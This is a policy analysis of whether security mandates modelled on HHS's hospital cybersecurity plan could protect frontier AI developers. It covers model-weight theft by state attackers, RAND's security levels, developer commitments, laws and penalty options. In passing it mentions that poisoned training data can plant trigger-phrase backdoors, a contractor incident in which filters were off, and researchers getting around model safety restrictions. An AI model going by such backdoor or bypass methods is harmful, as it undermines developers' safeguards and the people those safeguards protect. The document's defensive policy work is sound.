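New York's rule is the only new mandate in this group that hospitals already have to meet. The details of the Wyden-Warner bill come from its 2024 text, and those of the Senate-passed bill come from Cassidy's June 2026 text.

| Proposal or program | Money | Mandate | Penalty | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS's 2024 plan | $1.3 billion from Medicare | Essential practices, and possibly enhanced ones from 2031 | Medicare cuts of up to the whole market basket increase, plus 1% of the base payment from 2031 | Hospitals | Congress did not fund it |
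| Wyden-Warner bill | $1.3 billion from Medicare | Minimum standards, yearly audits and stress tests | Fines with no upper limit, and smaller Medicare cuts | All HIPAA organizations and business associates; Medicare payments and cuts for hospitals only | Reintroduced September 2026 |
| Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act | Grants, with no sum set | Multifactor authentication, encryption and monitoring, after 36 months | HIPAA fines, with leniency for recognized practices | HIPAA organizations, business associates and other private health organizations | Passed the Senate, waiting in the House |
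| HIPAA Security Rule rewrite | None | Detailed controls with deadlines | HIPAA fines | HIPAA organizations and business associates | Proposed; final rule due no earlier than July 2027 |
| New York's rule and grants | $650 million for technology, partly for security | A full security program | State enforcement | General hospitals in New York | In force |
| Rural Health Transformation Program | $50 billion for rural health, none reserved for security | None | None | States, which pass money to rural providers | Under way |
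| Warner's bill on advance payments | Medicare advances after an attack | Minimum standards for those that want an advance | No advance | Medicare providers and their suppliers | Lapsed in January 2025 |

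## What would a security mandate for frontier AI developers have to protect, and what binds them now?

The hospital proposals are meant to protect patients and their records. A mandate for frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have to protect the models, the methods for training them and the systems for building and running them. The hardest attackers to stop would be state intelligence services. European law already requires "adequate" security, while American law mostly requires developers to publish their own plans and follow them.

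### Weights, methods and internal systems

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND (2024), a policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words, on RAND's figures. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

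Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and may attract notice, and few people need to read them directly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation.

A mandate that covered only model weights would leave training methods unprotected, and these are much of what a rival wants. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone may be able to pass on a single idea behind such a gain in a short conversation. Developers keep these ideas in code, documents, chat messages and their employees' heads, and the researchers identified 44 ways outsiders could get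 them. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who says too much at a conference.

An intruder can also misuse a model without stealing it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included a version of Mythos Preview that did not block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic shut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, so even perfect protection for the stored weights would not have prevented the incident.

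An attacker who can alter training data or code might also sabotage a model, making it misbehave later, perhaps only in response to a particular phrase. RAND's 2024 report deals only with the theft of weights, so a mandate that copied its measures would also need measures against sabotage and misuse.

### State intelligence services

Criminals, disgruntled employees and industrial spies might try to steal a model. A state can spend more than any of them and keep trying for years. It can bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or work out secrets from the electromagnetic signals computers give off. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the director of the FBI implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and a news report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

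Chinese state groups have stayed inside important American networks undetected for months or years, according to IAPS. Foreign attackers also frequently break into high-security government systems. Since governments don't stop every state attack on their own systems, a mandate could more reasonably require developers to make theft slow, expensive and likely to be noticed than to stop every such attack.

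Some of the security work would fall to other companies, because a developer that rents its computers cannot alter the building or choose the other tenants. Many data center owners rent space to several customers in the same building, an arrangement that accounts for roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to Lawfare.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The report draws on the literature and on interviews with more than 30 experts, including senior staff at AI companies and government security specialists.

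| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
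| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

The control missing from Change Healthcare's portal belongs to the lowest level.

The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 is meant to slow theft, because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the only outgoing connection can carry 1 megabyte a second. The connection could send more than 150,000 words of text each second, but a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights. With a limit one tenth as high, the theft would take almost eight months. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would do little against attackers and seriously hinder legitimate users.

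RAND also called for independent layers of defense: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 percent at SL3, about 6 percent at SL4 and 0.4 percent at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. At SL5, a bribed administrator who could switch off five of the eight layers would raise the attacker's chance to 12.5 percent.

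RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some measures could take years because developers would have to change how they build data centers. RAND generally advised companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but to start early on the slowest measures if they expected to need a higher level soon.

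The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

RAND intended its lists of measures as guidance and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislature could order developers to reach SL4, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as reaching it.

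### Building for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. Its contributors include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March 2026, is designed to defend against an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

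Under the draft, a developer would train its models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the developer would keep the weights in smaller "enclaves", each in a single building. The enclaves would run only code the developer has tested and signed, and very little data could leave them electronically. Staff would have to carry encrypted drives to move a full set of weights between buildings. Developers that train one model across several data centers might have to stop.

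Several parts of the design still need work. Current AI chips lack some of the required protections, and chip makers need years to add them. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

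RAND is more optimistic about the narrower task of running models that have finished training. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that companies can already build SL5 data centers for this purpose. These would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. The restrictions would suit a government office with a few hundred users much better than a public chatbot or a research team that changes its model every day.

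Cost estimates are scarce. In a 2025 essay for IFP, a think tank, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national program whose full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, after testing smaller pilots. The essay doesn't break down the figure, which covers whole data centers, so the extra cost of security is presumably lower. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for bringing one developer to SL3 or SL4.

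Delay will probably make security more expensive, because building it into a data center costs less than adding it later, as IAPS notes. Developers and cloud companies are building data centers at record speed, with no established standard for what security to include.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic, which has published more than most about its plans, promises in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but belong to different scales. RAND expects SL3 to withstand insiders, while Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats it covers, according to Anthropic (2026). The controls Anthropic planned for ASL-3 include temporary access to weights with a second person's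 approval, and fake weights as bait for intruders.

For more dangerous future models, such as those that could replace its own researchers, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 across the industry, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace.

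The argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none has to reach SL4. A mandate covering all of them would remove the excuse, at least in the countries that adopted it.

Nevo's 2025 essay criticized two other developers. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models vulnerable to criminal syndicates and insiders. OpenAI, by Nevo's account, had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since.

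A promise also doesn't show what a company has already done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company has begun two ambitious security research projects, but the public version omits details of its current protections that could help attackers. The omission is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to verify those protections. An independent auditor with confidential access could verify them without disclosing the details.

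### Outside assessments

The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier developers at about SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states. A 2025 report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reached a similar conclusion about states. Its researchers had spoken to a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that could let a state steal weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal messaging system, but the company had not dealt with it.

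Some developers may have been below SL3 at the time. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights. That falls short of RAND's SL2, which allows weights only on servers. The speaker expected developers to end the practice, and some may have by now.

These are informed guesses by people who could not inspect the companies' systems. The public record of break-ins is also incomplete. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities, because it judged that the hacker was acting alone.

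### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

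The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives more detail. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They must also track every place they store unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, vet the people who can reach them and test their defenses with simulated attacks. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The code also asks for a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, and METR (2025), an AI evaluation group, pointed out that the code defines this term as going beyond best practice.

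California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular defense, so a modest plan is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes and explains the change.

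New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, relies on developers' cooperation. It disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release models, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier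 Model Framework* (2026).

| Rule | Security duty | Names specific practices? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" protection for models and infrastructure | No | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | A stated security goal and measures to meet it | Yes, but allows alternatives | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | No | $1 million per violation |
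| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a plan and follow it | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | None for developers | No | None |

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 percent of that revenue.

No federal law appears to require frontier developers to meet a set level of security. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

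### The missing standard

A regulator that wanted to require specific practices would have few finished standards to use. Existing data center standards don't fit AI well, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data moving between AI chips, and a data center that stops work to investigate an alarm loses expensive computing time. The foundation recommends adapting an established federal standard, as the SL5 Task Force did for its draft, until someone writes a new one.

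In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, issued draft basic recommendations for AI data centers. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on the subject includes talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a framework from the government's AI standards center. If RAND and NIST finish their work, a mandate could start with SL3 fairly soon and add higher levels as the technology allows.

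### What developers can pay

The companies behind frontier AI have very different finances. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, together planned roughly $700 billion of capital spending for 2026. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that some analysts expect spending by the largest cloud companies to pass $1 trillion by 2027.

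If SL5 facilities cost $30 billion, which is within Nevo's range, that would be about 4 percent of what those four companies planned to spend in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller. In early 2026, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of more than $20 billion, and Anthropic reported $14 billion. Both were growing so fast that these figures are out of date, but even with several times that revenue, neither could easily build such facilities alone. Both have relied on investors to help pay for computing.

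Most of the measures up to SL3 don't require new buildings, and either company could afford a large security team. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spent 5 percent of it on security, that would be $1 billion a year, as much as the SL5 draft expects a state to spend on a whole operation. The developer may still choose to spend less, because its customers, its rivals and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

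## Could paying first and mandating later work for frontier AI security?

HHS's sequence would fit the leading AI developers badly because they can pay for most of the security work themselves and the government buys too little from them to have much influence over them. The sequence would fit some of their suppliers better.

HHS never listed the conditions its hospital plan relied on, but there were six:

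1. Many hospitals could not afford the work.
2. Patients and neighboring hospitals bore much of the harm from an attack.
3. HHS had a list of practices that most of the industry accepted as sensible.
4. Medicare paid hospitals regularly and could pay them less.
5. Hospitals could take a few years to adopt the practices and still find them useful.
6. Someone could check whether a hospital had adopted them.

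HHS met the last condition only in principle, because it never said who would do the checking.

### The leading developers

Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Figures from the research firm Sacra imply revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. The $1.3 billion that HHS wanted for all the country's hospitals is about two weeks of that revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but a company that can raise $65 billion can pay for a security team, though it could less easily pay for data centers at SL5, RAND's highest security level.

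As with hospitals, much of the harm from an attack on an AI developer would fall on others. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in security, because a developer that spends heavily on it may fall behind rivals that don't. But developers have a motive that hospitals lack, since the model a thief would steal is the product they sell.

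Developers and regulators agree less on security standards than hospitals and HHS did. In a RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that developers' own security plans draw on a patchwork of standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with how the government treats nuclear facilities, which it sorts into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards. It proposes that federal agencies publish similar levels for AI within six months. That seems feasible for basic measures but is too short a time to settle how to stop attacks by a determined state.

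The government also has much less money to withhold from AI companies than from hospitals. The same framework puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million, which is less than Medicare spends on inpatient stays each day.

A list of AI developers that need subsidies would also go out of date faster than a list of hospitals. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $87 million in January 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If officials had listed needy developers at the start of 2024, they might have included Anthropic, and two years later they would have been subsidizing one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

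Checking compliance should be easier for frontier AI developers than for hospitals, because there are so few leading developers. Mitch and colleagues note that HHS at one point had only 60 investigators for HIPAA, which covers more than a million organizations. If 60 people investigated five developers instead, there would be 12 investigators for each.

The government doesn't yet have those people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the federal AI standards center as short of resources and powers, with precarious funding. Companies may supply some of the checking themselves. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord promises outside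 auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. California also passed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

The accord is voluntary, and the Defense Department's experience shows why outside auditors matter. The department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, but auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication. Many defense contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

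### Smaller developers, universities and suppliers

A developer with 40 employees has more in common with a rural hospital. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for defense contractors a serious barrier. Some have given up defense work. The government offered free advice and training where it could not relax the rules.

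Whether the public should pay for a small developer's security depends on the developer's model. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is well behind the frontier. If the developer publishes its weights, nobody needs to steal them, although an attacker could still tamper with the model before release.

Mitch and colleagues suggest sorting developers into tiers by how much computing power they use in training. Developers in the lowest tier would register their models, adopt basic controls and certify their own compliance, while those in the highest would have to defend against attacks by states. Few developers in the highest tier are likely to be poor, because training at that scale is expensive. A subsidy would be most useful to those in the middle.

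Many universities rely on federal research grants, which the government could withhold much as it can cut Medicare payments. In this way, they would fit HHS's plan better than any company. A university would need protection if its researchers had access to unreleased model weights or invented training methods worth stealing.

But universities also exist to publish, and their campuses are open. For a campus building that holds dangerous chemicals, Mitch and colleagues suggest controlling who can enter the building, because a fence around the campus would make little sense. A rule for AI labs at universities would need the same flexibility.

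Paying first and mandating later may best suit the companies that make parts for AI data centers. AI developers can't themselves add the protections that current chips lack. Nvidia can afford the work, but a small maker of tamper-resistant hardware may not be able to. Nevo proposes that the government help manufacturers adopt anti-tamper technology, including some that agencies have so far kept to themselves. Existing research programs for small businesses could provide the money, and specialists would test the resulting hardware by attacking it in government test facilities.

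Hardware makers don't receive a yearly payment like Medicare's that a regulator could cut. A regulator could instead forbid developers to buy uncertified parts after a set date. A supplier that didn't get its parts certified would lose its customers, which is a much stronger threat than a 3.2 percent cut.

| Condition | Leading developers | Smaller developers | Universities | Hardware suppliers |
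|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot afford the work | No, except at SL5 | Often | Often | Some |
| Others bear the harm | Yes | If the model is dangerous | If they hold weights or valuable methods | Yes |
| Agreed practices | Basic ones | Basic ones | Basic ones | Few for new protections |
| Government payment to withhold | Small | Rare | Research grants | Rare, but regulators could block sales |
| Time to phase in | Very little | Depends on the model | Depends on what they hold | They need years |
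| Way to verify | Good, with so few companies | Harder | Harder | Laboratory tests |

### The case for paying first

Nevo's program resembles HHS's sequence. The government would spend two or three years developing the tools to protect AI systems from the most capable states. Adoption could then "be required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily", depending on how urgent it had become. Unlike HHS, Nevo does not propose announcing a penalty at the start, so the case for copying the whole sequence is an inference from the hospital plan.

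The argument starts from the gap between the security a developer would buy and what the public needs. Suppose better defenses against states would cost a developer $1 billion a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. Suppose also that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The developer would expect to save only $300 million a year (6 percent of $5 billion), so it would not buy the defenses, even though they would save everyone else an expected $3 billion a year.

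A subsidy of just over $700 million a year would change the developer's decision. A penalty of the same size would also change it, at no cost to taxpayers, as long as the developer was sure it would have to pay. So the gap justifies government action but doesn't by itself justify a subsidy.

The better reason to pay is that some of the defenses don't exist yet. Companies can't be required to use them while the standards are unwritten and the chips aren't being made. Early payments could fund trials whose results every developer could use. For example, the government could pay two developers to test limits on outgoing data for a year, since RAND's experts disagreed about them. It could also have specialists attack the systems, and publish what it safely could. A regulator could then base a requirement on the results.

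Nevo also wants small pilot data centers that would run finished models but not train new ones. They could be used to test equipment and to hold any model found after training to be too dangerous to keep elsewhere. No single developer has much reason to build such a facility for its rivals' models.

Paying developers to cooperate might also make a later mandate easier to accept. Mitch and colleagues found that companies are more likely to comply with rules they helped to shape. They describe how the electricity industry developed voluntary reliability standards after a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Some utilities didn't fully follow the standards, and the industry's own standards body asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress didn't grant it until 2005, after several more blackouts, including the largest in the grid's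 history.

AI developers may not need any payment to accept a mandate. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But the request was mainly about dangerous models, and a company can welcome safety tests while resisting the cost of SL4. OpenAI also had another reason to want a federal law, since one national rule could be simpler to follow than the separate frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

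A mandate could even protect developers that want to cooperate. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow their development of AI, four subscribers to AI services sued them, along with Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Developers that agreed among themselves to spend more on security might face similar lawsuits. They would be less exposed to such claims if each was obeying a law.

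### The case against

A subsidy for the largest developers would mostly pay for work they could fund themselves. The electronic records program likewise paid hospitals that would have bought the systems anyway, and the AI companies are far richer. A payment large enough to influence Anthropic would also be hard to defend to taxpayers. If the government divided $1.3 billion equally among the five AI developers that signed the September accord, each would get $260 million. In late May 2026, InterCapital put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion, or about $260 million every two days.

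Promising subsidies could also delay security work, as it could for hospitals. A developer that waited two years for a subsidy might by then have several large data centers that needed expensive changes.

Congress might also repeal the penalty once the money had gone out, or let it lapse if the law had an expiry date. The federal security rules for chemical plants, one of the programs that Mitch and colleagues studied, became unenforceable in 2023 because their legal authority expired. Colorado also dropped its requirement for risk management programs in May 2026, when it replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

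The penalties for electronic records survived, partly because Congress had passed them together with the payments. An AI law could also combine payments and penalties, and hold back most of each payment until an auditor had confirmed the work. Developers would then have to cover the upfront costs. Large ones could easily do so, but small ones would need some money in advance, which the government would risk losing.

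### What could replace the Medicare cut

Eligibility for federal contracts looks like the natural substitute, because the government can set conditions for what it buys. Mitch and colleagues describe a system in which developers would need a security authorization to sell AI to federal agencies and would lose it if they fell short.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 gave some idea of how effective such a threat would be. The dispute was about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, not about theft. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the formal designation applied only to work on defense contracts.

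Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The loss could reach several billion if other customers were scared off too. These estimates come from court filings in which Anthropic was trying to show that the government had harmed it, so they may be high.

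A loss of $500 million would be about 1.4 percent of the $35 billion in revenue that Sacra's figures imply, while the HHS plan could have cost a hospital 3.2 percent of its Medicare base payments in the first year. Anthropic risked its defense work rather than accept the military's terms, which suggests a large developer might do the same to avoid a costly security rule. The threat is stronger if private customers treat federal authorization as a sign of quality and leave a developer that loses it.

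Fines would reach every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. Mitch and colleagues give example amounts:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as reporting an incident late.
- $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place.
- $10 million for critical failures, plus $5 million a day until the developer fixes them.

They suggest capping a developer's total fines at, for instance, 2 percent of its yearly revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $705 million, and the daily fines would reach the cap after about four and a half months. In the earlier example, the defenses were worth buying only if the developer faced a penalty of at least $700 million a year. A yearly fine at the cap would barely exceed that amount, so it would be enough only if the developer was almost certain to be fined. A small developer with $20 million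 in revenue could be fined at most $400,000, about the same as HHS's average payment to a high-need hospital.

License conditions would be much stronger. If a developer needed permission to release or run its most capable models, the government could suspend that permission until the developer's security met the standard.

The government came close to doing this in June 2026. On June 12, after researchers reported a way around the safety restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to export them. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The order also covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department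 lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

Anthropic was earning $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If the two models brought in half of that, and the company lost all of that half for 18 days, the order cost it about $1.2 billion. The true figure was probably lower, since many customers could have switched to its older models.

| Penalty | Possible cost to Anthropic | Main weakness |
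|---|---|---|
| Loss of defense work | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | The developer can walk away |
| Fines capped at 2% of revenue | About $705 million | May cost less than complying |
| Suspension of models that bring in half its revenue | About $64 million a day | So severe that a regulator may not use it |

Suspension also punishes customers, including any hospitals and government agencies that use the model. A regulator would hesitate to impose it for a missing document or an incomplete inventory, and developers know this. It would work best as a last resort after fines had failed, which is how Mitch and colleagues propose to use it. Unpredictable suspensions could also discourage research. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the June order could have a "chilling effect" because other developers might fear losing billions in the same way.

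Congress has not given any agency general power to license AI models, though several people want it to. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bipartisan House bill from September would require the National Security Agency to test whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons before they are released. For the bill to cover security as well, Congress would have to add a check of how well developers protect their models.

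The administration's framework for working with developers is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that the administration has not published it. Developers can't prepare for security conditions they haven't seen, so a license would need public rules to work as HHS's penalty was meant to.

### Three timetables

The table compares HHS's sequence with two alternatives for a hypothetical program for AI developers, created by Congress and starting in October 2024, the beginning of the first fiscal year after HHS published its hospital plan. Both alternatives would have required developers to meet RAND's SL2 from the start and SL3 a year later. One would have given aid to developers that could not pay, and the other would have spent public money only on research that everyone could use.

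| Period | Anthropic's models | Payments first, penalties from year three | Mandate with aid from the first day | Mandate with money only for shared research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to September 2025 | The Claude model of May 2025 | Payments, no penalties | SL2 required, with aid for those that need it | SL2 required, research begins |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Payments, no penalties | SL3 required, aid continues | SL3 required, trials of stronger defenses |
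| From October 2026 | Later models | First penalties | SL3 still required | Requirements rise as trials succeed |

According to Mitch and colleagues, Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not rule out its latest Claude model helping someone develop biological weapons. Less than a year later it had Mythos Preview, and by June 2026 the government considered its newest models dangerous enough to restrict. Under the hospital sequence, all of these models would have appeared before the first penalty.

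The models would still have had some protection, since Anthropic adopted stronger security for its May 2025 model without any legal requirement. But paying first and mandating later would have left the decision to each developer during two years in which the models became much more dangerous.

HHS's actual schedule was even slower. If an AI program announced in March 2024 had followed it, the first money would have gone out in October 2026 and the first penalties would begin in October 2028. By May 2026, five months before the first payment, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about 540-fold from its January 2024 level.

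An early mandate would have required regulators to turn RAND's new security levels into rules quickly, and they would probably have got some wrong. Some developers might also have needed more than a year to reach SL3, but regulators could have allowed more time for individual measures and still enforced the rest.

The two mandates differ mainly in who would get the money. If the government divided $1.3 billion in aid among 200 small developers, university labs and suppliers, each would get an average of $6.5 million, which could pay for a small security team for several years. Without such aid, some would probably stop working on advanced models, just as small contractors have left defense work. That would leave the largest developers with less competition.

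Spending the same $1.3 billion on shared research would not help small developers pay their security staff. But every developer could use a tested chip or a proven way to limit outgoing data, and the government would not have to decide which companies were needy. The money could cover pilots of the kind Nevo proposes, but not full-scale SL5 data centers.

The government could also split the money between aid for small organizations that hold something dangerous and research. The leading developers would pay for their own compliance. They could start at once with measures that need no further research, such as keeping model weights off laptops.
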